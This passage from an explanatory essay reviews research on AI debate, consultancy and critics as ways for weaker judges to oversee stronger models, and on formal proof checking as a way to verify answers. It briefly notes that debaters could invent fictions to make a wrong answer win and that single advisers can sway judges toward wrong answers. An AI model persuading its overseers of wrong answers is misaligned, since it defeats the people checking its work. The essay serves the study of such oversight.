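This would explain why most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked a source link, and why the readers Zhou and colleagues studied caught more errors in a diagram than in plain text. It also suggests that a chain of thought should help when following it takes much less effort than finding the answer, as with a marked path through a maze. Following thousands of tokens of reasoning about an unfamiliar subject may take more effort than most answers are worth.

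### Two advisers instead of one

Checking also takes less effort when someone else looks for the mistakes. In AI debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the models could read. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. When the judge was another model, making a single adviser more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it. People's confidence was better calibrated after debates, and if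 anything a little too low.

In that experiment, a tool marked which quotations really came from the story, so a judge could trust the evidence without trusting the debater. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. On all nine, the judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy is also a weak baseline, since a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%.

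A chatbot normally argues for the answer it considers right, so Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers that chose their own side. Judges who heard a single adviser were equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. In debates, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also somewhat more of the right ones. On questions without a hidden text, where the advising model was right 84% of the time, the strongest judge's overall accuracy was about the same with a debate as with a single adviser. Debate is therefore more useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

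Newer experiments with people also mostly favor debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, accuracy on claims about the disease rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after hearing one adviser. Hearing one adviser also tended to make them more confident, whether or not they were right.

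Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser. The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group started below chance, so some of it could come from people who guessed both times. The two final figures each have a margin of error of 10 or 11 points, so it is unclear whether debate left people more accurate than a single adviser did.

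Carro and colleagues also report that, among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. Confidence therefore helped identify right answers, but the most confident people were still overconfident by at least 10 points.

Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

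### A critic who is free to agree

The debaters in most of these experiments had to take a side. A critic who must object will object to right and wrong answers alike, so the judge can learn only from the content of an objection, not from its existence. The counterarguments that Palod and colleagues showed people had the same weakness.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defend its solution. Another copy of the model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Judges who heard the critic as well as the defense scored 7 to 16 points higher than those who heard only the defense in three of five pairings of models, and no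 differently in the other two.

Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A defense alone, by contrast, made judges more likely to agree with any answer. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing, so the remedy requires about one extra assessment per answer.

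In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. Those judges also did less checking of their own when they heard a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20b, the judge had done its own verification in 82% of cases after hearing only the defense, but in 31% after a full debate. The study had only five pairings, and the two problems always appeared together, so it can't show which one matters. But a critic seems to help only when the judge checks its objections instead of simply believing them.

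### Checks that don't depend on being persuaded

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. Nobody had to, because Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized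 Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that computer checks by an outside mathematician also confirmed the result.

A checker like this accepts any valid proof and rejects any proof with a gap, no matter how well it is written. A false claim almost never comes with a proof that passes, so a pass justifies near-certainty even for someone who can't follow a line of the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't, but that is much less work than reading the proof.

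Few questions allow such a check, because someone first has to state the question precisely enough for a computer to decide whether an argument settles it. Mathematicians can do that for a conjecture about prime numbers, but nobody can do it for whether a patient will respond to a drug or whether a candidate suits a job. Even a valid formal proof about the world can reach a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. Lean could confirm that a conclusion follows from a patient's blood pressure being 120, but it couldn't confirm that the patient's blood pressure was 120.

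Many other questions allow weaker checks, such as running a program on test cases, redoing a sum or opening a cited source. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) suggests rating such a check by how often it passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If these rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim gets through one check at most about 15% of the time and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. Independence matters because asking the same model to look again three times can repeat the same mistake.

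The best way to check a factual answer is usually against a record the model didn't write. This is the sound part of the argument for searching instead of reasoning longer. The model that settled on 2005 for John Mylopoulos cited the AAAI website without being able to open it, but a reader could have checked the site.
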